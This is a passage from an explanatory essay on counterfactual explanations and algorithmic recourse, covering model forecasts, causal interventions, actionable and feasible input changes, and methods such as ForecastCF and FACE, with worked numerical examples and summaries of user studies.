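# Actionable counterfactuals and causal interventions: when a suggested change to a model's inputs is something a person could do

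## Counterfactual explanations, forecasts and causal models

A counterfactual explanation states how a model's input would have had to differ for the model to give the desired output. Researchers developed the idea mainly for decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, and later applied it to forecasting. Suppose a shop manager uses a model that forecasts next week's sales from the sales of the week that has just ended. The forecast is lower than the manager would like, and a program attached to the model produces the explanation that the forecast would have met the target if this week's sales had been ten units higher. That can be an entirely correct description of the model, but the manager still has to decide what to do. Ten more sales might correspond to an advertising campaign, which the shop could run, or to a week of good weather, which nobody can arrange. Determining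 when a change to a model's inputs corresponds to something a person could do draws on research on explaining model outputs and on older research on cause and effect.

### The nearest counterfactual

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations as a way to explain automated decisions to people without describing how the model works internally. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned score p′ if those variables had had other values and "all other variables had remained constant".

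Usually a great many inputs would give the desired output, so Wachter and colleagues look for the one closest to the real input. They solve

arg min over x′, max over λ, of: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real input, a list of numbers such as the applicant's income and age, and x′ is a candidate counterfactual, the same list with some entries altered. The function f is the trained model, whose internal weights stay fixed during the search, and y′ is the output the person wants. The squared term grows with the gap between the candidate's output and y′, and λ is a positive weight on that term. The function d gives the distance between the real input and the candidate. "Arg min" means that the result is the x′ that makes the expression smallest, not the smallest value itself. If there is any gap, the expression grows without limit as λ increases, so the maximum over λ rules out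 every candidate that does not reach the target. In practice, a program solves for x′, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′.

The result is the nearest counterfactual, the input closest to the real one among all inputs with the desired output. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) formulates the problem directly as minimizing this distance, subject to the condition that the model's decision changes.

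Which change is smallest depends on how change is measured. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the absolute change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance of its values from their median, and adding up the results. A change of ten then counts for less in an input that varies widely than in one that hardly varies. Minimizing this sum also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which makes the explanation short.

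They show how much this matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades. One student had a predicted score of 0.17, where 0 is the average, a prior grade-point average of 3.1 and an entrance exam score of 39. The program looked for changes that would have given this student a prediction of exactly 0, and it found a different correct answer with each distance measure. With plain squared distances, and race held at its recorded value, it cut the grade-point average to 1.5 and lowered the exam score only slightly, to 38.4. With the weighted measure, it left the grade-point average alone and lowered the exam score to 34.

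The procedure requires no knowledge of causes. Wachter and colleagues take their concept from the philosophical analysis of belief, so a counterfactual explanation describes what would change the model's output, which need not reflect reality. They give the example of someone who considers a person trustworthy because the person is a Capricorn. A different birthday would change that opinion without making the person any more or less honest. They also acknowledge that their method uses no causal model and naively treats the variables as independent of one another. They argue that accurate causal models are hard to build and that many uses do not need one. This defence holds for an applicant who checks a file for mistakes, since a clerk can mistype an income without mistyping anything else. But Wachter and colleagues also want explanations to show people what they could change to get a better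 result next time, and independence is a much riskier assumption for that purpose.

### Input windows and target bands

Unlike a loan model, a forecasting model takes a series of recent values as input and usually returns several future values at once. The input series is called the input window, or the back horizon in some papers. One of the electricity models used in *ConTex* (Voets, Tercan and colleagues, 2026) takes in 288 hourly values, or twelve days, and returns the next 96, or four days.

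Such a model has no "refused" that could turn into "granted". Demanding an exact figure for each of 96 hours would be needlessly strict, too. Wang, Miliou and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting*, who introduced a method called ForecastCF, replaced the desired class with a target band: a lower and an upper limit for every future step. If the forecast covers T steps, the edited window has to produce values ŷ₁ to ŷ_T such that

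αⱼ ≤ ŷⱼ ≤ βⱼ for every step j from 1 to T

where αⱼ is the lower limit at step j and βⱼ the upper one. The limits may differ from step to step, so a user can ask for a steady level or for growth. Voets and colleagues then pose the problem much as Wachter and colleagues did. They look for the window that puts the whole forecast inside the band with the least change, and they count both the size of the change and the share of time steps it touches. The difference between the edited window and the real one is the input edit. Voets and colleagues call it an "intervention", although their formula refers to nothing outside the model; in causal work that word has a stricter meaning.

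Wang and colleagues illustrate their version with a product's sales over 14 days and a forecast for the next 12, which the user wants to rise. In the edited history, sales are lower on days 0 to 6 and higher on days 9 to 14. Wang and colleagues suggest that a price increase could bring about the lower sales and a marketing campaign the higher ones. They added this interpretation themselves, as the algorithm used only sales figures and had no data on prices or campaigns.

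Some forecasting models also use exogenous variables, which are inputs other than the target's own history, such as price, advertising or temperature. Kinjo (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables*, models each value of the target as a function of its own last m values and the last n values of every exogenous variable, plus noise, and then searches for edits to the exogenous variables only. Kinjo notes that a firm can typically control its advertising but not the weather, and so lets the user restrict the search to chosen variables. This brings the edit much closer to an action, but it leaves open whether the model has learned what happens when somebody changes the advertising budget or only what sales tended to be in periods when the budget was high.

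### Seeing a low price and setting one

Economists ran into this difference long before machine learning. In 1915 Philip Wright objected to a "law" that the economist Henry Moore had drawn from market data, which held that the price of a producers' good such as pig iron rises when output rises. In a passage reprinted in *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025), Wright imagined manufacturers trusting the law and doubling or quadrupling their output to raise the price. He suggested that Moore's prediction would then fail.

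Structural causal models make the objection exact. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one per variable, which specify how its causes and some unobserved factors produce that variable. Hardt and Recht, in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), compare it to a computer program that starts from random numbers and computes one variable after another. Here is a made-up one with two variables, for a baker who sells one kind of cake:

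- Price := £10 in a busy week, £8 in a slow week
- Sales := 120 in a busy week or 80 in a slow one, plus 10 for every pound by which the price is below £10

Busy and slow weeks are equally likely, and the baker's records show prices and sales but not which weeks were busy. (Causal modellers also call such background factors "exogenous", but they use the word differently from forecasters.) The sign ":=" is an assignment, which cannot be turned round like an ordinary equation. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) explains that the quantities on the right determine the variable on the left and are not merely correlated with it.

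In busy weeks the baker charges £10 and sells 120 cakes. In slow weeks the baker charges £8 and sells 80 + 20 = 100. Sales are therefore lower when the price is lower, and a model trained on the baker's records will forecast lower sales at £8 than at £10. The forecast will be right, because this baker cuts the price when trade is poor.

Now the baker decides to charge £8 every week. In the model, this is an intervention that replaces the price equation with the constant assignment Price := £8 and leaves the sales equation unchanged. Busy weeks then bring 140 sales and slow weeks 100, an average of 120. If the price is fixed at £10 instead, busy weeks bring 120 sales and slow weeks 80, an average of 100. Setting the lower price therefore adds 20 sales a week, although in the records the weeks with the lower price had 20 fewer sales.

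The usual notation keeps the two quantities apart with the do-operator:

| | Meaning | Average sales |
|---|---|---|
| E[Sales given Price = £8] | weeks in which the price happened to be £8 | 100 |
| E[Sales given do(Price := £8)] | all weeks, had the baker set the price to £8 | 120 |

*Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) attributes the gap between such quantities to confounders, which are common causes of the action and the outcome. In the bakery, the confounder is the state of the week, which affects both the price and the sales. If the baker had chosen prices by tossing a coin, the two averages would match.

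The gap can be large in a more realistic market, where price and demand affect each other. Balke and Pearl (1995), in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*, give an illustrative model of the coffee market. Each extra dollar on the price lowers household demand by 1.8 units, each extra unit of demand raises the price by 50 cents, and on average the price is $5 and demand is 10 units. If a government fixes the price at $7, expected demand falls to 6.4 units. If someone only observes a price of $7, expected demand is 9.66 units. Unlike a price fixed by a government, a price that has risen to $7 on its own is evidence that people want more coffee than usual, and this offsets most of the drop in demand that the higher price causes. By the same arithmetic, expected demand is 13.6 units when the price is set at $3 and about 10.3 when a price of $3 is observed.

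Balke and Pearl complain that policy analysts routinely used the observed average when they needed the average that would result from an intervention. This works only if past decisions did not respond to conditions, but governments set taxes and interest rates in response to conditions, and shops do the same with prices and promotions. A forecasting model trained on a shop's ordinary records therefore learns the observed average, like the person who reads the baker's books.

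### The shop's forecast

The shop from the beginning can now have numbers. Its model is as simple as a forecasting model can be, with an input window of one week, a single future value and no exogenous variables:

forecast for next week = 40 + 0.6 × this week's sales

This week the shop sold 100 units, so the forecast is 40 + 0.6 × 100 = 100. The manager would like it to be 106. The model gives 106 when sales are 110, because 40 + 0.6 × 110 = 106. The counterfactual input is therefore 110, and the input edit is +10. A target band from 106 to 112 would give the same answer, since the search stops at the nearest edge of the band.

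The search of Wachter and colleagues approaches 110 as the weight λ increases. Let the distance be the number of units by which sales change. With λ at 0.1, the best candidate is still 100, because any move adds more to the distance than it takes off the weighted penalty for missing the target forecast. With λ at 1, the candidate is about 108.6 and the forecast 105.2; with λ at 10, they are about 109.9 and 105.9. Larger weights bring the candidate arbitrarily close to 110. With only one input, there is also no disagreement over the distance measure like the one that produced two answers for the law student.

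So the explanation is correct, unique and easy to check, since the model returns 106 when sales are set to 110. It doesn't include price or advertising. In causal notation the edit looks like do(Sales := 110), an intervention that sets sales from outside and disconnects them from their usual causes. The shop can't do that, because customers decide how much they buy and the manager can only change things that influence them. Karimi and colleagues describe explanations of this type as telling people where they need to get to but not how to get there. *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2022) attributes the omission to the information each task requires. A program can find the edit using only the relation between the model's inputs and its prediction, but to recommend an action it also needs to know how the inputs depend on one another in the world. The shop's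 formula doesn't contain that information, so it yields the figure 110, for a week that is already over, but no action that would have sold the other ten units.

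## Nearby, plausible, actionable and feasible changes

The edit to the shop's input is small, and the shop may well have sold 110 units in many other weeks. Researchers have proposed several such conditions for treating an edited input as advice, but most concern the numbers in the input rather than the actions that produce them.

### Four properties

As before, x is the real input and x′ the edited one.

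| Property | An edited input x′ has it if | What a program needs in order to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Near | its distance from x is small | a distance measure |
| Plausible | it resembles data that occur in reality | a sample of real data |
| Actionable | it differs from x only in variables that the person can influence, and only within permitted limits | a list of those variables and limits |
| Feasible | some action available to the person, with all its consequences, would produce x′ | a list of actions, and knowledge of what each one does to every input |

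An edited input can be nearby, plausible and actionable without being feasible. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant's income in thousands of pounds, plus twice the number of years in their current job, is at least 50. One applicant earns £40,000 and has been in the job for three years, which gives a total of 46. Suppose also that incomes typically differ from the median income by £10,000, and job lengths from the median length by two years. The nearest counterfactual, by the weighted distance of Wachter and colleagues, is an income of £44,000 with three years in the job. The bank has many customers like that, so this input is plausible. It is also actionable, because people can influence what they earn.

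This applicant has only two options, though. A rival firm offers £45,000 starting now, and the present employer will give a £2,000 raise in a year. Taking the new job resets the years in the job to zero, so the total drops to 45 and the bank refuses again, even though the new income is higher than the one in the explanation. Waiting for the raise gives 42 + 2 × 4 = 50, and the bank approves after only half the suggested increase. No available action leads to £44,000 and three years, so the edited input isn't feasible. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) includes a diagram of the same situation, with the new job on the refused side of the line and the raise on the approved side.

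Authors don't use these words consistently. Karimi and colleagues take "feasible" to mean "possible to do" and "plausible" to mean "possibly true, believable or realistic", and they note that specialists in optimization use "feasible" for both. In their example, a higher credit score is plausible, since the data may contain similar people who have one, but nobody can change a credit score directly. Other authors call an input feasible if it occurs in the data, or if a list of rules permits the edit. Anyone who gets a "feasible" counterfactual from a program therefore has to find out which condition the program checked.

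### Distance and density

Programs keep counterfactuals near the original inputs by using a distance measure, usually one weighted by the spread of each input, as in the example above. Barocas and colleagues object that this weighting is not enough to put different inputs on a common scale. The spread of incomes and job lengths among a bank's customers doesn't show whether a particular customer would find it harder to earn £4,000 more or to stay in a job two years longer.

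A counterfactual very close to the original input can be implausible. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, point out that it may resemble an adversarial example, an input altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to flip the model's output. Researchers add plausibility constraints to exclude such inputs. The simplest allows only inputs that occur in the training data. Another requires a minimum density, meaning that similar cases must be common.

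In *FACE* (Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations), Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) go further and require common cases all the way from the real input to the edited one. They compare four candidates for the same refused case. A is the nearest and B lies well inside the approved class, but few real cases resemble either. C and D both lie among many real cases. C is closer to the refused case than D is, but a sparse region lies in between. Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend D because an unbroken run of real cases leads to it.

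To find such a candidate, their program treats every training example as a point and links the points that lie close together. Each link has a cost, which in their experiments was

cost of the link from xᵢ to xⱼ = −log p((xᵢ + xⱼ)/2) × distance between xᵢ and xⱼ

where p is the estimated density, here at the midpoint of the link. With natural logarithms, a step of length 1 costs 0.69 where the density is 0.5 and 4.6 where it is 0.01, so a detour through common cases can be more than six times as long and still come out cheaper. The program removes links that break rules supplied by the user, such as a change of sex or a fall in age. Among the examples that the model approves with enough confidence, and that lie in dense enough regions, it then picks the one with the cheapest route.

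Poyiadzi and colleagues tested this on an artificial data set and on images of handwritten digits, where the route led from a zero through a series of other zeros to an eight. Nobody in either test had to carry out a change. A later paper, *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025), treats it as a hypothesis of the method that a change is actionable if a path to it exists. This hypothesis can easily fail. The points along the route are different people, each recorded at one moment, and perhaps none of them ever moved from one point to the next. The shop's records might contain weeks with sales of 101, 102, 103 and so on up to 110, which form a path with small steps. If sales rose along it only because the weather was warmer, the manager can't take even the first step. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) compared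 FACE with methods that recommend sequences of actions, and had to apply FACE's changes in a random order because FACE supplies only a target example.

The user has to supply the rules about sex and age, because density alone would permit a path through younger and younger applicants. Poyiadzi and colleagues call such knowledge "essential" in a footnote.

Data can also make a feasible change look infeasible. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) warn that a person may be able to change the decision in a way that nobody in the training data has used. For example, a shop that has never advertised has no record of a week with advertising, but it can still buy an advertisement.

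### Action sets and their costs

Ustun and colleagues start from what the person may change. For a real input x, they look for an edit a that solves

minimize cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here +1 is the favourable decision, and A(x) is the action set, a list of the edits permitted to someone with input x. Their word for a is "action", although a is still a change to numbers. An input is immutable if the only permitted change is zero. It is conditionally immutable if it can change from some values but not from others. Whether someone has a doctorate, for example, can change from no to yes but not from yes to no. The action set can also require whole numbers for inputs such as the number of credit cards a person has.

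The method is limited to linear classifiers, which multiply each input by a fixed weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. This makes the search an integer program, a standard optimization problem, and existing software either finds the easiest permitted change or proves that none exists. An ordinary search that finds nothing can't prove that no such change exists. In a hypothetical example, the applicant receives a list of alternatives: cut the number of credit cards from five to three, reduce a debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

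For costs they use percentiles, which are positions in the ranking of the whole population. One of their cost functions is

cost = the largest value, over all changeable inputs j, of |Qⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ) − Qⱼ(xⱼ)|

where Qⱼ gives the share of people whose value of input j is at or below the given one. A cost of 0.25 means that the person has to move at least 25 percentiles on some input. A second function depends on the share of people still ahead. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income halves that share, while moving from the 50th to the 55th reduces it only from 50% to 45%, so the first move costs over six times as much. By default, both functions assume that equal moves are equally hard for every input, although an expert can adjust this.

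These tools can reveal problems that don't show up in accuracy figures. In data on 30,000 credit card customers, Ustun and colleagues assumed that people could change only their education and their spending and payment patterns. When they adjusted a routine training setting so that the model ignored more inputs, test error barely changed, but fewer people had any permitted way to get a favourable decision. The median difficulty score for the changes people needed to make also rose from 0.20 to 0.39. They traced the lack of recourse to an input that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted, and suggested replacing it with one for recent defaults. In another data set, they trained a model without data from anyone under 35. The median young adult then needed a shift of 66 percentiles, compared with 14 under a model trained on everyone.

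Whether the suggested changes are actionable depends on the action set, however, and a human has to write it. In the second data set, every input except age and number of dependents could change. The changes listed for a 28-year-old include reducing the number of payments 30 to 59 days late from one to zero, and raising the number 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. The applicant could achieve the first only by waiting for the record to lapse, which may never happen, and the second would mean paying a bill two months late.

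Even a sensible action set wouldn't have helped the applicant with two job offers. It would allow a higher income, and the program would add £4,000 without changing the years in the job. Similarly, Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that people who follow their lists may still fail if they unknowingly change something the list leaves out.

### Age, degrees, temperature and other people's budgets

Some variables, such as age, are hard to classify as changeable or unchangeable. Ustun and colleagues treat age as immutable, while Karimi and colleagues, in a test on German credit data, allow it to increase but not decrease. In that test, a search that ignored causal relations made the absurd recommendation that a 32-year-old man be 38 with the same loan amount and repayment period. He will be 38 in six years whatever he does, but his income, debts and time in the job will also have changed by then,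 so the edited input is feasible only if it includes those changes.

A degree raises the same difficulty because it takes several years to earn. A suggested change that adds a doctorate but leaves age the same passes the usual rules, but nobody who starts studying today can achieve it. A test of feasibility therefore has to specify how much time the person has. Barocas and colleagues imagine an applicant who could qualify for credit either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in the job six months longer. If getting the raise would take six months of gruelling work, the applicant might as well wait. But if a better-paid job is available immediately and the applicant needs credit urgently, it is more useful to suggest raising income.

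The same variable can be actionable for one person and not for another. For example, a shop can only observe the temperature, while a farmer can set it by building a greenhouse. Karimi and colleagues describe rice growers who influence it by choosing where to plant, since moving 100 metres uphill may lower it by about 1 °C. The move also affects other growing conditions.

Karimi and colleagues put credit scores in a separate category, "mutable but non-actionable", for variables that people can influence but cannot set. By the broader definition in the table above, a credit score is actionable because people can raise it by paying off debts. People can also influence sales but cannot set them, so whether sales count as actionable likewise depends on the definition.

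An advertising budget seems much easier to change, because somebody can decide to spend more. Whether a shop manager can do so depends on who sets the budget. If head office sets it for all its shops, head office can add £500, but the manager can only ask for the money. The forecast may be a good argument for that request, but it can't serve as an instruction to the manager.

Barocas and colleagues conclude from difficulties like these that changes in features (model inputs) do not map cleanly onto actions. They accept that the translation is often easy, as when someone who should have fewer lines of credit cancels a card. But people can do this only because they already know how the world works, and in harder cases they may not know what would change an input at all. Someone can increase their income through a new job, a raise or longer hours, and each takes a different amount of time and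 affects the other inputs differently. Applicants can also improve a number in ways the lender never had in mind, and Barocas and colleagues regard such "gaming" as another result of the same gap between features and actions. They argue that the only sure remedy is to build the model from inputs that are part of the causal mechanism behind the outcome. A forecasting model whose only inputs are past sales falls far short of this.

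### Whose actions count

Most methods use one list of changeable inputs for everybody. Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, give each person a separate list. Hard constraints rule out inputs that the person cannot change, even if others can. Soft constraints express how difficult the remaining inputs are to change, and the program multiplies the penalty for changing each one by a personal weight. The paper proposes that people mark what they cannot change, then rank or score the rest, before the search begins.

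They tested the effect on partly artificial loan data with four inputs that people can in principle change: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. One method was an exact search that was given all the causal equations and accepted only plausible results. The other was a neural network trained to produce recommendations quickly. Its training encouraged plausible recommendations but did not enforce them. The table shows validity, the share of people for whom the edited input gets the desired decision from the model. It also shows the share of the network's recommendations that were plausible, meaning at least as likely under the data as the person's real input.

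| Inputs each person could change | Exact search: valid | Network: valid | Network: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

Nearly everyone had a way to a favourable decision when all four inputs could change, but only about a fifth had a plausible one when just one input could. The network's validity stayed high largely because it recommended unusual combinations of values. The average cost changed little, but it covers only valid recommendations, so it leaves out the people for whom the search found none.

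Rankings did less damage. The exact search's validity stayed at 95.9%, and the share of people told to change their least preferred input fell from 61% to between 39% and 49%, depending on how steeply the weights rose. For the network, that share fell from 85% to 3% or 4%, but plausibility dropped from 89% to between 53% and 63%.

Budde and colleagues also built a case in which race affected none of the inputs, only which two of them a person could change. The cost and plausibility of recommendations then differed between racial groups, and an audit that assumed everyone could change the same inputs would have missed this. They chose these constraints to illustrate the problem and drew the preferences in their other tests at random, so we can't tell from the figures how many real applicants lack options. Real constraints may well occur together, since a person who can't earn more may not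 be able to save more either.

### Advice that hides the reason

A search limited to things a person can do may conceal why the model decided as it did. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) imagine a bank that refuses a loan to a 65-year-old. Age weighed most in the decision, and the nearest counterfactual is that the applicant would have got the loan if five to ten years younger. Nobody can act on that, so a recourse program discards it and returns another true counterfactual, that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had $50,000 less debt and earned $20,000 more a year. The applicant gets advice but doesn't learn that age was the main obstacle, which might have been grounds for a complaint.

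They add that such advice shifts responsibility onto the person who receives it. They compare this to a landlord whose building burned quickly because its materials broke the fire regulations, and who tells the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had kept fountains along the walls instead of furniture. They also see an opportunity for abuse, because a complex model may allow thousands of counterfactuals for one decision and a company can pick those that hide a bias, much as a researcher can try different analyses until one looks significant. They conclude that explanations should aim first to help people understand, even if this means describing changes that are impossible in the real world.

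A lender could answer much of this by providing both kinds of information. US credit law already requires lenders to give the specific reasons for a refusal, and Ustun and colleagues propose adding their list of changes to that notice. They acknowledge that these changes do not reflect the main reasons for a prediction. Barocas and colleagues likewise distinguish a statement of reasons, which justifies a decision the lender has made, from a counterfactual, which guides the next application. Dropping the requirement that changes be actionable would not be enough to reveal the main reason. A nearest counterfactual is the smallest change that would alter the decision, and the input it changes need not be the one that counted most against the applicant. In the example of the 65-year-old, they are the same input because Sullivan and Kasirzadeh set it up that way.

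I find this reply a convincing answer to the claim that recourse and understanding compete, but the worry about selection remains because the lender still chooses which of the many possible changes to list.

The same can happen with forecasts. If the shop's forecast is low because the season is ending, a program that is allowed to change only the advertising budget will return a larger budget, and the manager may wrongly conclude that weak advertising caused the low forecast.

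### Experiments with users

Researchers have tried few of these methods on people. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, cite a survey that covered over 100 ways to generate counterfactuals and found user tests for only 21% of them.

Kuhl and colleagues compared near and plausible counterfactuals in an online game. Players fed a pack of aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants, and the pack grew or shrank according to a rule the players had to work out. After every second round of the 12, they saw which choices would have given better results. One group saw the nearest better choice, while the other saw only choices that occurred in the training data. The researchers expected the second group to learn more. They recruited 100 people, removed those who failed checks for attention and effort,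 and analysed 40 in the first group and 34 in the second.

Instead, players who saw the nearest choices had significantly larger packs in the last two rounds, although the difference over the whole game was not significant. The groups were about equally good at naming the plants that mattered, and they rated the feedback as almost equally helpful. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that plausibility did not help newcomers because they had no idea which alien diets were common, and that the plausible suggestions were further from what they had just tried. Players could choose any number of leaves, so every suggested change was feasible, unlike for a loan applicant with few options. The experiment is therefore evidence about learning an unfamiliar rule.

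Upadhyay and colleagues came closer to that position by including a fact that wasn't available to the model. Participants played career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and each course added one star. The counsellors could choose up to four courses over three semesters, and they earned a bonus of 10, 5 or 1 cents if the student reapplied successfully after one, two or three semesters. Some counsellors saw a counterfactual (a set of star ratings that would have succeeded) for some students and "reason codes" (a ranked list of the three most important skills) for others. In the "misaligned" cases, the timetable meant that following the counterfactual took three semesters, although another choice of courses would have succeeded in two.

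A further experiment replaced the single counterfactual with bars showing how much each skill counted, and the next replaced it with two counterfactuals side by side. In each cell below, the second figure is for the reason codes.

| Compared with reason codes | Participants analysed | Successful reapplications | Average semesters, misaligned cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 100 | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.90 / 2.47 |
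| Bars for each skill | 100 | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.62 / 2.52 |
| Two counterfactuals | 102 | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.95 / 2.36 |

A single counterfactual did not significantly raise the success rate, and when it conflicted with the timetable, it delayed the students by almost half a semester. Most participants simply followed it. With the ranked list, many noticed that the most important skill was not offered in the first semester and chose courses in the next skill on the list. Two counterfactuals raised the success rate considerably, and they also saved time when one of them fitted the timetable. When neither did, they led to the longest delays.

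The researchers designed the misaligned timetables so that only one of the seven successful combinations of courses took two semesters. The experiments therefore show that a counterfactual can steer people away from a better option, but they don't measure how often this happens to real applicants, who also have far more at stake than a few cents. Participants still preferred the counterfactuals to reason codes in the first experiment (74%), and 75% preferred the pair in the third.

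## Methods that edit the inputs of a forecast

In the counselling experiments, a timetable listed the courses that would give students the stars they needed in four skills. A forecasting model's inputs may be hundreds of past values of a single variable, such as hourly electricity demand, and there is no similar list of what would have raised demand in a particular hour. Fewer researchers have worked on forecasting inputs. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026) surveys counterfactual methods for time series classifiers and names forecasting as a direction for future research. Of the few methods that exist for forecasts, some edit the target's own past values and others edit exogenous variables.

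### Pushing a forecast into its band

ForecastCF, the method of Wang and colleagues, edits the target's own past. It needs a model whose output changes smoothly with its inputs, as a neural network's does. The search starts from the real input window and repeats the following steps:

1. Run the model on the current window and compare each forecast value ŷⱼ with its limits αⱼ and βⱼ.
2. Set a mask vⱼ to 0 for every forecast step inside the target band and to 1 for every step outside it.
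3. Compute a loss from the steps outside the band.
4. Work out how the loss would respond to a small change in each past value (the gradient), and move each past value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Stop when every forecast step is inside the band, or after a fixed number of rounds.

With the squares that their gradient formula implies, the loss is

loss = sum over j of vⱼ · [(ŷⱼ − αⱼ)² + (βⱼ − ŷⱼ)²]

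If the shop's forecast is 100 and the band runs from 106 to 112, the loss is 6² + 12² = 180. When the forecast reaches 104, the loss falls to 2² + 8² = 68, and at 106 the mask switches it off. Without the mask, the loss at 106 would still be 36, and the search would keep moving the forecast towards the middle of the band. The program recalculates the mask in every round because all the forecast steps depend on the same past values, so a change that brings Thursday's forecast into the band can push Friday's out.

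This loss has no term like the distance d(x, x′) that Wachter and colleagues minimize. A window that satisfies the band has a loss of zero, however much it differs from the real one. The result stays close to the real window only because the search starts there, takes small steps and stops at the first success. Wang and colleagues rescaled the data so that the training values ran from 0 to 1, set the step size to 0.001 and allowed at most 100 rounds. They used Adam, a standard optimizer that adapts the step to each input and usually moves an input by no more than about the step size in each round. A past value could therefore shift by up to roughly a tenth of the training range. This limit comes from the search settings, so it would be the same for cash withdrawals, share prices and blood pressure.

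### Several histories for one forecast

The consequences are easiest to see in a model that reads two past values. Suppose the shop replaces its model with

forecast for next week = 10 + 0.6 × last week's sales + 0.3 × sales the week before

Sales were 100 in both weeks, so the forecast is 10 + 60 + 30 = 100. The manager wants 109. A pair of changes to the sales figures reaches that target if 0.6 times the first change plus 0.3 times the second equals 9. Infinitely many pairs satisfy this, so the program needs a rule for choosing one.

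| The program minimizes | Change to last week | Change to the week before |
|---|---|---|
| the sum of the squared changes | +12 | +6 |
| the sum of the absolute changes | +15 | 0 |
| the larger of the two changes | +10 | +10 |

Squaring penalizes large changes more heavily, so the first rule spreads the edit over both weeks in proportion to their weights in the model. The squared changes then add up to 144 + 36 = 180, compared with 225 if only last week changes. Under the second rule, the spread-out edit totals 18, and changing only last week reduces the total to 15.

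ForecastCF would end up close to the third row, although it doesn't minimize any of these quantities. The gradient for last week is always twice the gradient for the week before, but Adam divides each gradient by its own recent size. This cancels the factor of two, so both weeks rise at the same rate until the forecast reaches 109. Ordinary gradient descent, which doesn't do this division, would end up at the first row.

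All three edited histories come from the same model, sales and target. The distance measure, or the optimizer where there is no distance measure, determines the shape of each edit, and the calculation uses no information about promotions. Someone who plotted the histories might still mistake +15 in a single week for a short promotion, +6 followed by +12 for a campaign gaining strength, and two weeks at +10 for a lasting improvement. Wang and colleagues interpreted the curve in their own example in terms of price changes and campaigns, but a different optimizer might not have produced that shape. The program can also set each week separately, whereas Schlegel and Seidl point out that a change at one time step can influence later ones.

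### Valid, close and compact

Wang and colleagues tested ForecastCF on six collections of time series: monthly banking data, daily cash machine withdrawals, monthly tourism figures, monthly financial series, the share prices of S&P 500 companies, and the blood pressure of 1,035 cardiovascular patients. The forecasts ranged from eight hours ahead for blood pressure to 24 months ahead for tourism. The researchers trained four kinds of neural network on each collection, for a total of 24 combinations.

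They scored the edited windows on four measures, which later papers adopted:

- The validity ratio is the average share of forecast steps inside the band.
- Stepwise validity counts only an unbroken run from the first step, so a forecast that misses the band on the first day earns nothing for the days after it.
- Proximity is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the edited window and the real one, so lower is better.
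- Compactness is the share of past values that stay within a small tolerance of the original.

In the two-week example, the edit of +12 and +6 has a distance of about 13.4 and a compactness of 0. The edit of +15 has a slightly larger distance, 15, but a compactness of 0.5 because it leaves one of the two weeks unchanged.

Wang and colleagues compared the method with two simple baselines. BaseNN retrieves the training window whose actual continuation came closest to the middle of the band. BaseShift multiplies every value in the real window by the same factor. The table gives the validity ratio and the distance for one of the four networks, a recurrent network called a GRU.

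| Data | ForecastCF | Retrieved window | Shifted window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 78.1%, 0.17 | 47.4%, 1.52 | 50.6%, 0.27 |
| Cash withdrawals | 100%, 0.50 | 87.9%, 2.00 | 69.9%, 0.38 |
| Share prices | 68.8%, 0.66 | 27.6%, 3.45 | 33.9%, 1.00 |
| Blood pressure | 94.1%, 0.15 | 63.9%, 1.73 | 55.0%, 0.26 |

ForecastCF had the highest validity in all 24 combinations, with ratios from 55.7% to 100%, and left the most values unchanged. The retrieved windows were far from the window being explained because the retrieval rule did not take that window into account. Shifting the whole window gave a closer result than ForecastCF in eight of the 24 combinations.

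When Wang and colleagues lengthened the forecasts, validity rose on most of the data sets, but the edits became larger and changed more values. Their rule for setting the input window implies that it lengthened along with the forecast. If it did, some of the extra distance would come from adding up more values. A second test, on the banking data, is easier to interpret. Validity fell and the edits grew as the desired forecast moved further from the typical level of the window, up to 50% in either direction. Widening the band raised validity and made the edits smaller.

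The difficulty of the target therefore matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues made theirs fairly easy by centring the start of each band on the median of the window they were about to edit.

### One edit function for all windows

Voets and colleagues object to such targets because the goal then changes with the input. A grid operator who has to keep demand below a fixed limit can't move the limit whenever demand is high. For *ConTex*, they set the bands from the range of forecasts a model produces across a whole data set, and made the task harder by choosing levels the model seldom forecasts.

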